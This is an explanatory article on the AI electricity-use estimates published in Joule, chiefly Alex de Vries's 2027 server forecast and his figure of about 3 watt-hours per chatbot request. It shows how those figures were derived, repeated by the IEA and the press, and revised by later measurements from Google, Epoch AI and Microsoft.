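# Joule, the Cell Press energy journal, and its estimates of AI's energy use

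## What Joule is and how computing's electricity use is estimated

*Joule* is a monthly energy research journal from Cell Press, an imprint of Elsevier. Its articles range from laboratory work on energy conversion and storage to analysis of whole energy systems, and a small number deal with the electricity that computers use. Short pieces by the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries, who now publishes as Alex de Vries-Gao, supplied some of the most repeated figures on the energy use of artificial intelligence: a 2023 forecast for 2027, a 2023 figure of about 3 watt-hours per chatbot request, and a 2025 estimate based on the capacity of chip-packaging plants. *Joule* has also published work that disputes such figures. For instance, Microsoft researchers argue that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large AI systems run (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference,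 efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*).

Cell Press (2017) named Philip Earis the first editor of *Joule* on 23 February 2017. He had studied physics at Cambridge, launched the journal *Energy & Environmental Science* at the Royal Society of Chemistry, and then founded a non-profit that installs solar equipment in off-grid communities in western India. *Joule* was Cell Press's second physical-sciences title, after *Chem*, and Earis wanted it to bring together energy researchers working at different scales and in different disciplines. The Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue dates the first issue to 6 September 2017. Earis was still editor-in-chief when Cell Press prepared its *Supporting Publications* page for a 2021 conference.

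Researchers cite *Joule* often. In July 2026, LetPub listed its CiteScore (roughly, citations per article over four years) as 50.4, the highest among 79 general energy journals. This journal-wide average doesn't show how closely anyone checked a particular four-page article.

### Commentaries and peer review

De Vries's 2023 and 2025 pieces on AI are commentaries, which are short articles that argue a point, rather than research articles, which give a full account of original work. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* blurred this difference by introducing the 2023 commentary as "a peer-reviewed analysis" without giving a basis for the label.

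Zhu (2020), then an associate editor at *Joule*, described the usual review process at Cell Press in *Essential Tips For Publishing in High-impact Journals*. A full-time in-house editor reads the manuscript, discusses it with colleagues, and either returns it to the authors or sends it to outside reviewers, who judge the technical quality of the data and whether the data support the conclusions. It is unclear whether de Vries's 2023 commentary, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, went to outside reviewers. The portal of de Vries's university, VU Amsterdam, lists it under "Comment / Letter to the editor" with no mention of peer review, but tags a later research article, de Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, as peer-reviewed. An editor may still have asked for outside opinions on the commentary, but the listing is a reason not to repeat the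 magazine's phrase.

Peer review might not have resolved much of the doubt about the estimates in these commentaries. The arithmetic is short enough for any reader to redo, but the inputs are uncertain, and reviewers could not have checked them because the companies that hold them do not publish them.

### From power to energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and its unit is the watt. Energy is power multiplied by time. A heater that draws 1,000 watts for one hour uses 1,000 watt-hours (Wh). For whole industries, it is easier to measure power in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours, the scale of a country's yearly electricity use. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year.

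In *The Carbon Cost of the Internet*, Masanet (2026) compared a large data center from before the AI boom, at about 70 MW, with one from after it, at 1 GW. Running at full power all year, the older site would use 0.6 TWh and the newer one 8.76 TWh.

Equipment rarely runs flat out, though, and three further terms deal with the gap. Rated power is the maximum that a device's makers designed it to draw. The utilization rate, in the estimates discussed here, is the share of rated power that an analyst assumes the hardware draws on average. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means 20% extra for cooling and the like. Put together:

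energy per year = number of devices × rated power × utilization rate × PUE × 8,760 hours

Suppose that companies install one million AI accelerators, the chip packages that do the heavy computing, each with a rated power of 1 kilowatt. Together they have a rated power of 1 GW. With a utilization rate of 60% and a PUE of 1.2, they use 6.3 TWh a year. With full utilization and a PUE of 1.5, the answer is 13.1 TWh. The count of chips is the same in both cases and the result has doubled. (Counting only accelerators also leaves something out. They sit in servers, eight to a machine in the NVIDIA models that matter here, alongside processors, memory and fans that draw power too.)

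Both PUE values in that example are realistic. According to Liebreich's *Generative AI*, the average across data centers fell from 2.7 in 2007 to 1.5 in 2021, and the best sites reach about 1.1. De Vries similarly told Scientific American that cooling adds around 10% at Google and 50% at an average data center, so where AI servers are housed matters a great deal. PUE is easy to mistake for a measure of consumption. If a site with 10 megawatts of computing and 5 of overhead grows to 15 and 6, its PUE improves from 1.5 to 1.4 while its total draw rises from 15 megawatts to 21.

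AI hardware uses electricity for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A training run takes far more energy than answering a request, but inference goes on continuously, and Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, think it may become the larger share as adoption grows. Nobody outside the companies knows the present split. De Vries cited a historical balance at Google of 60% inference to 40% training, but added that ChatGPT had changed this balance because training it took little energy compared with running it. The split matters when estimating energy use, because a count of installed chips covers both phases, while a figure for energy per request covers only inference.

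### Estimating without company data

The most reliable way to determine how much electricity data centers use is to measure it. Ireland's statistics office does this with data from the country's electricity network, and found that data centers' use rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. Researchers call an estimate that starts from such totals top-down. They can seldom make one, and only one of the 46 publications that Mytton and Ashtine (2022) reviewed in *Sources of data center energy estimates* took this approach. AI's use is harder to estimate because, as de Vries-Gao points out, data center operators' environmental reports do not separate AI work from everything else. Even if a company's total is accurate, AI's share of it has to be guessed.

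A bottom-up model starts from the equipment. The analyst takes shipments of each kind of server, works out how many remain in service, multiplies by the power each draws in typical use, and adds storage, networking and cooling. The leading American example is the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), produced by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) with funding from the US Energy Department. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls it the best technical baseline for US demand. The LBNL report estimates that American data centers of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023 and projects 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. That wide range shows how much even a careful model depends on its assumptions about chip shipments and how hard the chips will run.

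Counting chips sold is a simpler version of the same method. An analyst takes the sales of a dominant supplier, or the output of a factory that most of the chips must pass through, and multiplies by rated power. One person can do this quickly from public information. But sales figures don't include utilization or the buildings that will house the chips, the two factors that doubled the answer in the example above.

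The remaining approach multiplies energy per request by the number of requests. In his talk, Masanet explained that any "per activity" figure is a total impact divided by a total amount of activity. He compared it to a bus's emissions per passenger-kilometer, which depend on the fuel, the size of the bus and how many people are on board. Similarly, a chatbot server uses little energy per request when it handles many at once, and more when it is half idle. A figure worked out for one model, on one kind of hardware, at one level of traffic may therefore be badly wrong for another. Forecasters have often gone further and multiplied energy per query by expected user growth, which Mytton calls weak extrapolation and "never a good way to think about data center energy consumption".

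### De Vries and the Bitcoin precedent

De Vries studied cryptocurrency's energy use before he turned to AI. He took a master's degree in economics and business in Rotterdam, founded the blog Digiconomist in 2014 and became a blockchain specialist at the accounting firm PwC in 2015. Digiconomist has run a Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index since late 2016, according to the biographical note in de Vries (2019), *Renewable Energy Will Not Solve Bitcoin's Sustainability Problem*. By 2023 he was a data scientist at the Dutch central bank and a doctoral candidate at VU Amsterdam. He declared no competing interests in the 2023 commentary, but his biography there describes Digiconomist as a company "dedicated to exposing the unintended consequences of digital trends". His public standing therefore rests on finding such consequences, which readers may want to keep in mind.

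His first well-known article in *Joule*, *Bitcoin's Growing Energy Problem* (2018), presented its estimates in much the same way as the later work on AI. He put the Bitcoin network's draw at no less than 2.55 GW, about 22 TWh a year, and used an economic model to argue that it would move toward 7.67 GW, about 67 TWh a year, close to Austria's consumption. He then used estimates of mining-machine production to suggest that the network could reach the higher figure within the year.

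Other analysts' estimates varied just as widely. *Bitcoin energy use*, a commentary from the International Energy Agency, listed published estimates, including de Vries's, that ranged from about 20 to 80 TWh a year. Mytton and Ashtine noted that on 15 July 2022, de Vries's Digiconomist index stood at 132 TWh a year, while the University of Cambridge's index stood at 81 TWh, with a theoretical maximum of 136 TWh. De Vries's method therefore produced a main estimate close to Cambridge's maximum, though one day's readings cannot show who was right. Bitcoin's electricity use is also easier to estimate than AI's, because its protocol is open and anyone can see how much computing the network performs, while AI companies publish no equivalent figure.

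The IEA also objected to comparing Bitcoin's energy use per transaction with that of payment cards, because the Bitcoin network's energy use does not depend on how many transactions it processes. With chatbots, more requests do require more computing, so the objection applies only to the electricity a data center would use regardless of how many requests it handles.

### Koomey, Masanet and the case for bottom-up models

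Jonathan Koomey, who runs the firm Koomey Analytics, and Eric Masanet, who holds a chair in sustainability science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, have long argued that people overestimate how much electricity computing uses. Both co-wrote the LBNL report. In a 2021 commentary, also in *Joule*, they described four common pitfalls that lead researchers to exaggerate. The main lesson, as Koomey (2021) summarized it in *Our new article published today in Joule*, is that data traffic can grow without energy use growing, because efficiency may improve just as fast.

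Koomey and Masanet have interests too. The partial client list on Koomey's website includes AMD, Intel, IBM, Samsung and Microsoft, which make chips or run data centers. The list has no dates and does not link clients to particular studies. A university initiative provided all of Masanet's funding for *Understanding AI Energy Use*. Nuoa Lei, who has written with both men and was another of the LBNL report's authors, now works at Amazon.

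The two camps disagree mainly about whether efficiency saves energy. De Vries told Scientific American that "efficiency boosts demand", so more efficient machines do not save energy in the end. Economists call this idea the Jevons paradox, and Koomey, in *MIT processor database just released*, calls it fallacious. He and Masanet point out that data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, but that after the industry turned its attention to efficiency, it grew little from 2010 to 2018 even as demand for computing soared. They attribute the rise in AI's consumption to the rapid spread of a new technology, not to better efficiency.

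The 2010s are evidence against de Vries's general rule, but they are a weaker guide to AI's future electricity use. Much of the saving then came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms and into large cloud data centers. Mytton points out that AI laboratories start in the large data centers, so this saving is not available to them. The flat line in electricity use from 2010 to 2018 also comes largely from bottom-up models by Masanet, Koomey and their colleagues.

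### Two Joule papers on method

David Mytton, then at Imperial College London, and Masaō Ashtine of the University of Oxford reviewed 258 estimates of data center energy use in 46 publications from 2007 to 2021, tracing 676 links from the estimates to their sources. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed publications, and 38% were reports without peer review. Another 11% were broken web links, and 10% were cited too vaguely to find. Many of the publications relied on private data, with 43% using figures from the market-research firm IDC and 30% from the network-equipment maker Cisco. Estimates that looked independent often traced back to the same IDC figures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

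Global estimates for 2020 alone ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh, and the highest estimate for 2030 was 8,253 TWh. The most extreme figures came from extrapolation, which takes a baseline from another study and applies a growth rate. Mytton and Ashtine traced one such assumption, that energy use rises with network traffic, from a 2013 paper to a 2015 paper and then to a 2019 report by The Shift Project, a French think tank, which many news outlets cited. By then, later research had contradicted the assumption. Mytton and Ashtine suggest that journalists and other readers ask how old an estimate and its sources are, what kind of method it uses, and whether its sources and calculations are open to inspection. They advise against using an estimate if its sources and calculations can't be checked.

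By 2024, estimates of AI's electricity use had the same problem. In *To better understand AI’s growing energy use, analysts need a data revolution*, Masanet, Lei and Koomey (2024) conceded that bottom-up models of AI data centers "will never be a perfect crystal ball", but argued that companies could make them far more useful by releasing certain critical data. Without those data, they warned, analysts may have to take shortcuts that are more uncertain, explain less and are harder to defend. As the LBNL example shows, the inputs that matter most to such a model are how many accelerators companies have bought, how many remain in service, and how hard they run.

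De Vries wanted much the same thing. He had told Scientific American the year before that his analysis was "really hard to do" for lack of information, and that regulators should perhaps require AI developers to disclose their energy use. Both camps also had Bitcoin in mind. Koomey and his co-authors recalled, in the closing passage he posted in *Our new article in Joule* (Koomey, 2024), that mining's electricity demand grew moderately for years and then rose sharply while analysts were still struggling to fill the gaps in their data and models. They wrote that AI data centers have much more room to grow.

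## The 2023 forecast of 85 to 134 terawatt-hours a year by 2027

Much of de Vries's October 2023 commentary, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, is about how much electricity a chatbot uses per request and how much Google would need if every search used one. De Vries thought that outcome unlikely. For "a more pragmatic projection" of AI's worldwide electricity use, he multiplied the number of servers NVIDIA might sell by the power each can draw.

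### The calculation

De Vries began with 2023, when he expected NVIDIA, with an estimated 95% of the AI server market, to deliver 100,000 AI servers. A DGX A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts (kW), and the newer DGX H100 draws up to 10.2 kW. Running at full power all year, 100,000 of these servers would draw 650 to 1,020 megawatts and use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh. He called this "almost negligible" compared with an earlier estimate of 205 TWh for all the world's data centers.

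For 2027 he changed only the number of servers, from 100,000 to 1.5 million. That gives a power demand of 9.75 to 15.3 GW, or 85.4 to 134.0 TWh a year. The low end assumes that every server draws as much as an A100 machine, and the high end assumes that every server draws as much as an H100 machine. Both assume exactly 1.5 million servers, so the range isn't a margin of error. The same method would give 57 to 89 TWh if NVIDIA sold 1 million servers, and 171 to 268 TWh if it sold 3 million.

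### Where the 1.5 million came from

De Vries cites a MarketWatch article of 24 July 2023 for both server counts. Its headline reported an analyst's view that NVIDIA could unlock $300 billion in AI revenue by 2027. Elsewhere in the commentary, de Vries puts the cost of 512,821 A100 servers at about $100 billion, or $195,000 each. At that price, 1.5 million servers would cost $292 billion, close to the analyst's figure. The electricity forecast is therefore probably a stock analyst's revenue forecast converted into electricity use.

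De Vries based the 2027 date on production limits at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips. TSMC was struggling to expand CoWoS, the process that joins processor and memory in one AI accelerator package, and the trade newspaper DigiTimes had reported that a new plant for it would start volume production in mid-2027. De Vries expected the shortage to last for several years and NVIDIA to be shipping 1.5 million servers by the time the plant opened. But he gave no figure for the plant's output, and a plant that opens in the middle of a year can supply only a small part of that year's servers. As evidence that sales were on course, he pointed to a 141% rise in NVIDIA's data center revenue from the previous quarter, which is thin support for a sales figure four years away.

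### Which way each assumption pushes the result

Assuming that servers run at full power raises the estimate, as de Vries acknowledged. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) cites a study in which chips drew only 37% to 72% of their rated power even at peak workload. Server load at AI data centers also repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

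Leaving out cooling lowers the estimate. De Vries told Scientific American that he would have included it "if there were any data to go on". If the servers average 65% of rated power in data centers with a PUE of 1.2, the range falls to about 67 to 105 TWh. With a PUE of 1.5, the average for data centers in 2021, it is 83 to 131 TWh, close to what de Vries published. The two omissions he named could therefore roughly cancel out.

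He also assumed that servers in 2027 would draw no more power than those of 2023. This lowers the forecast, because newer chips draw more, and the low end was never very likely for 2027. Kamiya and Coroamă give the rated power of NVIDIA's later B200 chip as 1,000 watts, so the eight chips in a server need 8 kW alone, while a complete A100 server needs 6.5 kW.

The range also excludes chips from makers other than NVIDIA. These made little difference in 2023, but de Vries expected NVIDIA's market share to shrink. If it fell to 75%, and rival machines drew similar power, the range for all makers would be 114 to 179 TWh. He also excluded second-hand hardware. He calculated that former miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum might switch a fifth of their graphics chips to AI, which could add as much as 16.1 TWh a year.

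### One year's servers or all of them?

The largest omission is every server that NVIDIA sold before 2027. De Vries wrote that by then the company "could be shipping" 1.5 million units, but that figure covers only one year's sales, and most of the machines sold in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would still be running. His range therefore estimates how much one year's sales would add to electricity use. But he introduced it as a projection of worldwide AI-related consumption and compared the 2023 figure with the total for all data centers, so readers could easily mistake the range for AI's total.

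Kamiya and Coroamă read the forecast as covering only the servers added in one year. They assumed that sales grew linearly from 2023 to 2027, added up the servers sold over that period with an allowance for older ones, and arrived at 236 to 365 TWh in 2027. If sales instead grew by the same percentage each year, fewer servers would be sold in the early years, and the total would be about 176 to 271 TWh.

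| Servers counted in 2027 | Full power, no cooling | 65% utilization, PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2027 only (de Vries) | 85–134 TWh | 67–105 TWh |
| All in use, sales rising in a straight line (Kamiya and Coroamă) | 236–365 TWh | 184–285 TWh |
| All in use, sales growing by a constant percentage | 176–271 TWh | 137–211 TWh |

The same confusion affects the 2023 figure. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that AI used 30 to 50 TWh that year, or 10–15% of data center electricity. The electricity use de Vries called almost negligible was only the newest part of that total.

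They wrote their review of more than 100 publications for 4E, an energy-efficiency program whose members are 14 countries and the European Commission. They found that most forecasts of AI's electricity use, like de Vries's, are based on shipment figures, which often come from manufacturers' projections, expert interviews and economic trends. The reviewers graded the quality of studies of data centers as a whole, but declined to grade any of the AI forecasts because so few forecasters explain their methods in full. They called de Vries's 2023 figure a "solid" estimate of growth, but noted that he did not disclose the assumptions behind the acceleration to 2027.

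### How the press and the IEA used it

De Vries ended the commentary by warning against both extreme pessimism and extreme optimism. He wrote that limited resources would probably restrain AI's growth in the near term, but that it was too optimistic to expect efficiency to offset all of that growth in the long term. In its press release, Cell Press compared AI's possible electricity use with that of a small country. The comparison is numerically fair, since the middle of the range, 110 TWh, is about what the Netherlands uses in a year. But it doesn't show that the figure assumes servers running at full power and counts only those sold in a single year.

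Scientific American kept both conditions, describing 1.5 million servers a year "running at full capacity", but said they would consume "at least" 85.4 TWh, which presents the low end of a full-power calculation as a minimum. In the accompanying interview, de Vries was more restrained than the headline, which referred to a "shocking amount of electricity". He expected growth to be "somewhat slow" at first and thought it might accelerate in a couple of years as server production increased.

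By the following spring, Physics Today's *Will AI’s growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024) had presented the forecast as a total for all AI. It reported de Vries as saying that global electricity demand for AI could exceed Argentina's entire consumption by 2027, so he may have encouraged this reading himself.

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, used the server forecast in its *Electricity 2024* report. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reprints the passage, which puts NVIDIA's 2023 shipments at 100,000 units that "consume an average of 7.3 TWh of electricity annually". The reprinted text does not name de Vries, but 7.3 is the midpoint of his range of 5.7 to 8.9 TWh, and Kamiya and Coroamă identify his commentary as the source. The IEA's wording is firmer than his. De Vries wrote that NVIDIA was expected to deliver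 100,000 servers, but the IEA wrote that it had shipped them. The IEA also replaced his "up to", which signaled full power, with "an average".

The IEA also expected the AI industry to use at least ten times as much electricity in 2026 as in 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă give the agency's figure for 2026 as 90 TWh and conclude that it probably mistook one year's additions for AI's total consumption. They found the same misreading in a 2024 article in *Nature*. TweakTown also quoted the IEA passage in a story about a chip executive's warning that AI could take a quarter of American electricity by 2030. The mistake made AI's future electricity use look smaller than de Vries's assumptions implied, whereas critics of such numbers usually complain of exaggeration.

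### How the forecast has fared

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that what it calls AI-optimized servers used 95 TWh of electricity in 2025, and forecast 175 TWh for 2026 and 258 TWh for 2027. The table lists cooling separately, and its lines add up to the total for all data centers, so these figures cover every AI server in use but not the cooling. They differ in scope from de Vries's range, which covers one company's sales in one year.

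The forecast was too low as a total for AI's electricity use. Consumption reached the range in 2025, two years early, and on Gartner's figures it passes the top in 2026. The forecast looks much better as an estimate of what one year's server sales would add. Gartner expects AI servers to use 83 TWh more in 2027 than in 2026, and de Vries's 1.5 million servers would use 56 to 87 TWh at 65% utilization, without cooling. The comparison is loose because Gartner's increase includes other makers' chips, subtracts the electricity that retired machines had used, and counts new servers for only part of their first year.

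Gartner's estimates are also an unreliable benchmark. Gartner (2024) forecast that data centers would need 500 TWh in 2027 to run "incremental AI-optimized servers", 2.6 times the 2023 level. That implies about 192 TWh in 2023, twice what the firm now gives for 2025. Gartner may have changed what it counts or lowered its estimates, but Kamiya and Coroamă could find no published method to show which. Its recent editions are more consistent. Gartner (2025) gave 93 TWh for 2025, close to the later figure of 95, and forecast 432 TWh for 2030.

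### The argument over growth

Forecasts of runaway electricity use by computers have a poor record, which is central to Daniel Castro's argument in *Rethinking Concerns About AI’s Energy Use* (2024). Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cited a 1999 Forbes forecast that the internet would use half of the American grid's power within a decade. He also cited a French claim that watching Netflix for half an hour causes the same emissions as driving almost 4 miles, when the correct distance was 10 to 100 yards. His third example was a 2019 estimate in which researchers overstated the emissions from developing one translation model by a factor of 88.

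Those estimates failed because of false assumptions and conversion errors. Castro identifies no such errors in the forecast of 85 to 134 TWh, which he doesn't discuss. He criticizes the Google search scenario, which de Vries had already called unlikely. Kamiya and Coroamă review much of the same history and agree that the lower estimates usually proved closer to the truth, but they still conclude that the present growth is real. By their estimate, the data centers of 60 of the largest operators doubled their electricity use between 2018 and 2023, and those of the four largest more than tripled theirs.

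Castro's stronger argument is that chips and data centers are expensive, and companies won't keep offering services that cost more than they earn. Kamiya and Coroamă used this argument to test forecasts. They calculated that to use 100 TWh a year, companies would need 11.4 million B200 chips running at full power, at a cost of over $340 billion. They therefore dismissed forecasts of 700 to 900 TWh for 2030 as unrealistic and projected 200 to 400 TWh. Gartner's forecast for 2027 already falls within that range, even without counting cooling, so cost has probably limited AI's energy use less than they expected. Gartner now describes AI capacity as "constrained by power availability".

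Koomey doubted the demand for AI. He told Physics Today that the excitement recalled the dot-com craze and the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks in the 1990s, and that he was "very skeptical" that AI would take over the whole economy. A slump could still leave many servers idle, and a forecast based on sales and rated power would not account for that. Demand has held up so far, though. Gartner estimates that AI servers' electricity use grew by 84% in 2025 and expects the same growth in 2026.

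De Vries replied to the skeptics that AI would grow faster than engineers could make it efficient. Roberto Verdecchia of the University of Florence agreed, telling Physics Today that developers were racing to release better models and had no time to improve efficiency. Castro and de Vries both cite a counterexample, Google's GLaM model, which was nearly seven times the size of GPT-3 but took 2.8 times less energy to train. Castro infers that efficiency will limit consumption, while de Vries infers that more efficient training will lead people to train and use more models. The evidence since then favors de Vries on total energy use, though Verdecchia was wrong about efficiency. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and that new, energy-intensive uses have offset the savings. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, which would be an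 example of the Jevons paradox.

Other analysts thought totals of this size were far too low. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined chip shipments with operators' planned capacity, building permits and satellite images. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, its 2024 estimate was about 200 TWh for AI in 2025, within a range of 80 to 350, and about 650 TWh in 2028. For 2027, the market-research firm IDC forecast 146 TWh and the bank Morgan Stanley 224 TWh. All of these exceed de Vries's range if it is read as a total. Kamiya and Coroamă called the SemiAnalysis work "very robust and detailed", but Gartner's 95 TWh for 2025 is less than half of SemiAnalysis's central estimate and close to the bottom of its range.

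## The figure of 3 watt-hours per chatbot request

In the same commentary as his forecast for 2027, de Vries estimated that one exchange with a large language model, the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT, uses about 3 Wh of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. Journalists and energy agencies repeated the figure for years, usually without the calculations behind it.

### Two calculations

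De Vries got to 3 Wh in two ways, one of which was a comparison with search. In February 2023 the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Google had said in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, and ten times that is 3 Wh. But the search figure was 14 years old, and the chairman was talking about the financial cost of computing, of which electricity is only a part.

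The other calculation started from ChatGPT's hardware. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel and Ahmad (2023), estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 A100 servers. De Vries calculated that these servers would use 564 MWh a day if each ran at its maximum power of 6.5 kW. Patel and Ahmad had assumed 13 million daily users receiving 15 responses each, or 195 million requests a day, which works out to 2.9 Wh per request.

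De Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh because the figure is for servers running constantly at full power. Patel and Ahmad had assumed that the hardware stood idle half the time. If an idle server drew a quarter of its maximum power, the figure would be 1.8 Wh. But de Vries left out cooling, and a PUE of 1.2 would raise 2.9 Wh to 3.5 Wh, so "at most" isn't strictly correct.

Nobody had measured ChatGPT's servers, so Patel and Ahmad estimated their number from guesses about the model and its use, including an average response of 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), or about 1,500 words. They said the result fitted public remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked readers to challenge their assumptions. De Vries noted that the two calculations agreed, but this is weak support for the figure because one relied on a remark about cost and the other on guesses.

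He also had one measured figure, from BLOOM, an openly available model about as large as GPT-3, which had used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) explains why this is a poor guide to a commercial service. Researchers ran BLOOM in 2022 with little traffic and without batching, the standard practice of processing many requests at once on the same hardware.

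### If every Google search used a chatbot

Patel and Ahmad also estimated that Google would need 512,821 A100 servers to put ChatGPT behind every search. De Vries converted this to 80 GWh a day, or 29.2 TWh a year, about as much electricity as Ireland uses. All of Google used 18.3 TWh in 2021. Another firm, New Street Research, had estimated 400,000 servers, which would use 22.8 TWh a year. De Vries divided each estimate's daily electricity use by 9 billion searches and got 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per request.

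The 8.9 Wh figure comes from dividing the scenario's energy use by too few searches. Patel and Ahmad scaled up ChatGPT's servers to Google's traffic, which they assumed was 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, not 9 billion. So dividing 80 GWh by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh, the same as the ChatGPT figure. With 9 billion searches a day, the scenario would need 9.5 TWh a year, a third of Ireland's consumption.

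De Vries thought the scenario unlikely, and Patel and Ahmad had already written that it was "never going to happen". De Vries argued that people would not adopt the technology that fast and that NVIDIA could not make the servers. The servers would cost about $100 billion, or $33 billion a year if Google spread the cost over three years, while he put Google Search's yearly operating profit at about $42 billion. Electricity and other costs could use up the remaining profit.

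Four days after their earlier article, Patel and Ahmad (2023) reported in *Peeling The Onion's Layers* that 84 real answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot averaged about 350 tokens, not 2,000. They lowered their estimate of the added yearly cost from $36 billion to $3 billion by assuming shorter answers, Google's own chips, and no language model for a fifth of searches. De Vries's commentary, published eight months later, cites only the earlier of the two articles.

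### How the figure spread

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the figure of 3 Wh per request or said that ChatGPT used ten times as much energy as a Google search. Three-quarters gave an energy estimate without mentioning uncertainty or even a source. Only 5% urged caution or called for transparency.

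Luccioni and colleagues trace the figure to the Alphabet chairman's remark and Google's 2009 blog post. They object that the chairman had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, and that search technology had changed since 2009. Both objections are fair, but they apply only to the comparison with search. They leave out SemiAnalysis's calculation from ChatGPT's servers, which produced the number that energy agencies used. The search comparison gives 3.0 Wh (ten times 0.3 Wh), so a writer who gives 2.9 Wh is relying on SemiAnalysis's calculation, even if unknowingly.

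In its *Electricity 2024* report, as quoted by S&P Global, the IEA wrote that ChatGPT "requires 2.9 watt-hours for a request" and that 9 billion such searches a day would need almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. The quoted wording omits de Vries's qualifier "at most". The 10 TWh is the total consumption of the chatbot searches, but if they replaced ordinary searches at 0.3 Wh each, the increase would be 8.5 TWh.

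*Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power industry, included the comparison in its key messages. It repeated the 29.2 TWh Google scenario and the chart of energy per request, including the mistaken 8.9 Wh, but left out de Vries's reasons for thinking the scenario unlikely. This had a limited effect on the report's forecasts, because it projected American data center demand from assumed growth rates of 3.7% to 15% a year rather than from energy per request.

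Reporters then cited these institutions. Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) labeled EPRI's sentence a "Stunning stat". Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credited EPRI with the 2.9 Wh and added the 10 TWh. The Star's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) cited the IEA and applied 2.9 Wh to "every request", without saying that it is an estimate. Readers of any of these articles would think a large research body had calculated the number, but it came from a four-page commentary and a newsletter's guess at OpenAI's server count.

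*Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, by Tanner, Belle and colleagues at the Brookings Institution (2026), still gave 2.9 Wh per request, but as an estimate for 2024. It added that newer measurements put the median at 0.24 to 0.3 Wh. It said that energy per request "has fallen" to this level, which implies that the whole gap is progress, but part of it comes from the assumptions behind the older number.

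*Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a guide for regulators produced with the group GridLab, warned against citing "amazing factoids" before analyzing them independently. Analyzing the 2.9 Wh figure would have been easy, because Patel and Ahmad's assumptions were in the free part of their article. Anyone who opened it could have seen that the figure was for a 1,500-word answer.

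### What companies and outside analysts reported in 2025

Altman wrote in 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. He did not say how long the query was, which models or hardware he included, or whether OpenAI had measured or estimated the figure.

In a fuller account, Google's researchers put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh, using measurements from across the company's own machines. Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that the AI chips account for only 58% of this. The rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, spare machines and data center overhead. Counting only the chips would give 0.14 Wh for the same prompt.

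Epoch AI, a research group, had reached a similar figure in February 2025 without company data. Its analysts assumed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, used 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to produce each token, with two calculations per parameter. A 500-token answer then takes 100 trillion calculations. An H100 chip can do 989 trillion a second, but the analysts assumed a tenth of that speed in practice, so the answer takes one chip about a second. They allowed 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the server and building, and assumed that it draws 70% of that on average. The result is 1,050 watt-seconds, or 0.3 Wh.

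The estimate is for a short question. By the same method, a request with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, would use 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens would use almost 40 Wh. Epoch AI also notes that the typical figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4 Wh under other assumptions about the model and its hardware. The estimate is therefore close to Google's and OpenAI's figures partly by luck, though Ritchie is right in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the numbers seem to converge around 0.3 Wh. She reports that the IEA now quotes both companies' figures.

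### The Microsoft study

The most detailed challenge to the 3 Wh figure also appeared in *Joule*. Oviedo and colleagues multiplied a server's power draw by the time it takes to generate an answer, then added data center overhead. For example, if a server with eight H100 chips draws 7.1 kW and produces 3,000 tokens a second across all its users, a 300-token answer takes up a tenth of a second of the server's time. The answer therefore uses 0.2 Wh, or 0.24 Wh with 20% overhead (a PUE of 1.2).

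They repeated this calculation 10,000 times for each model, drawing the power, the overhead and the length of the answer at random from plausible ranges. Token speeds came from published tests of busy servers. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, and answers with a median length of 300 tokens, the median energy was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so the researchers also tried a median of 5,000 tokens. The median energy rose to 3.91 Wh, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

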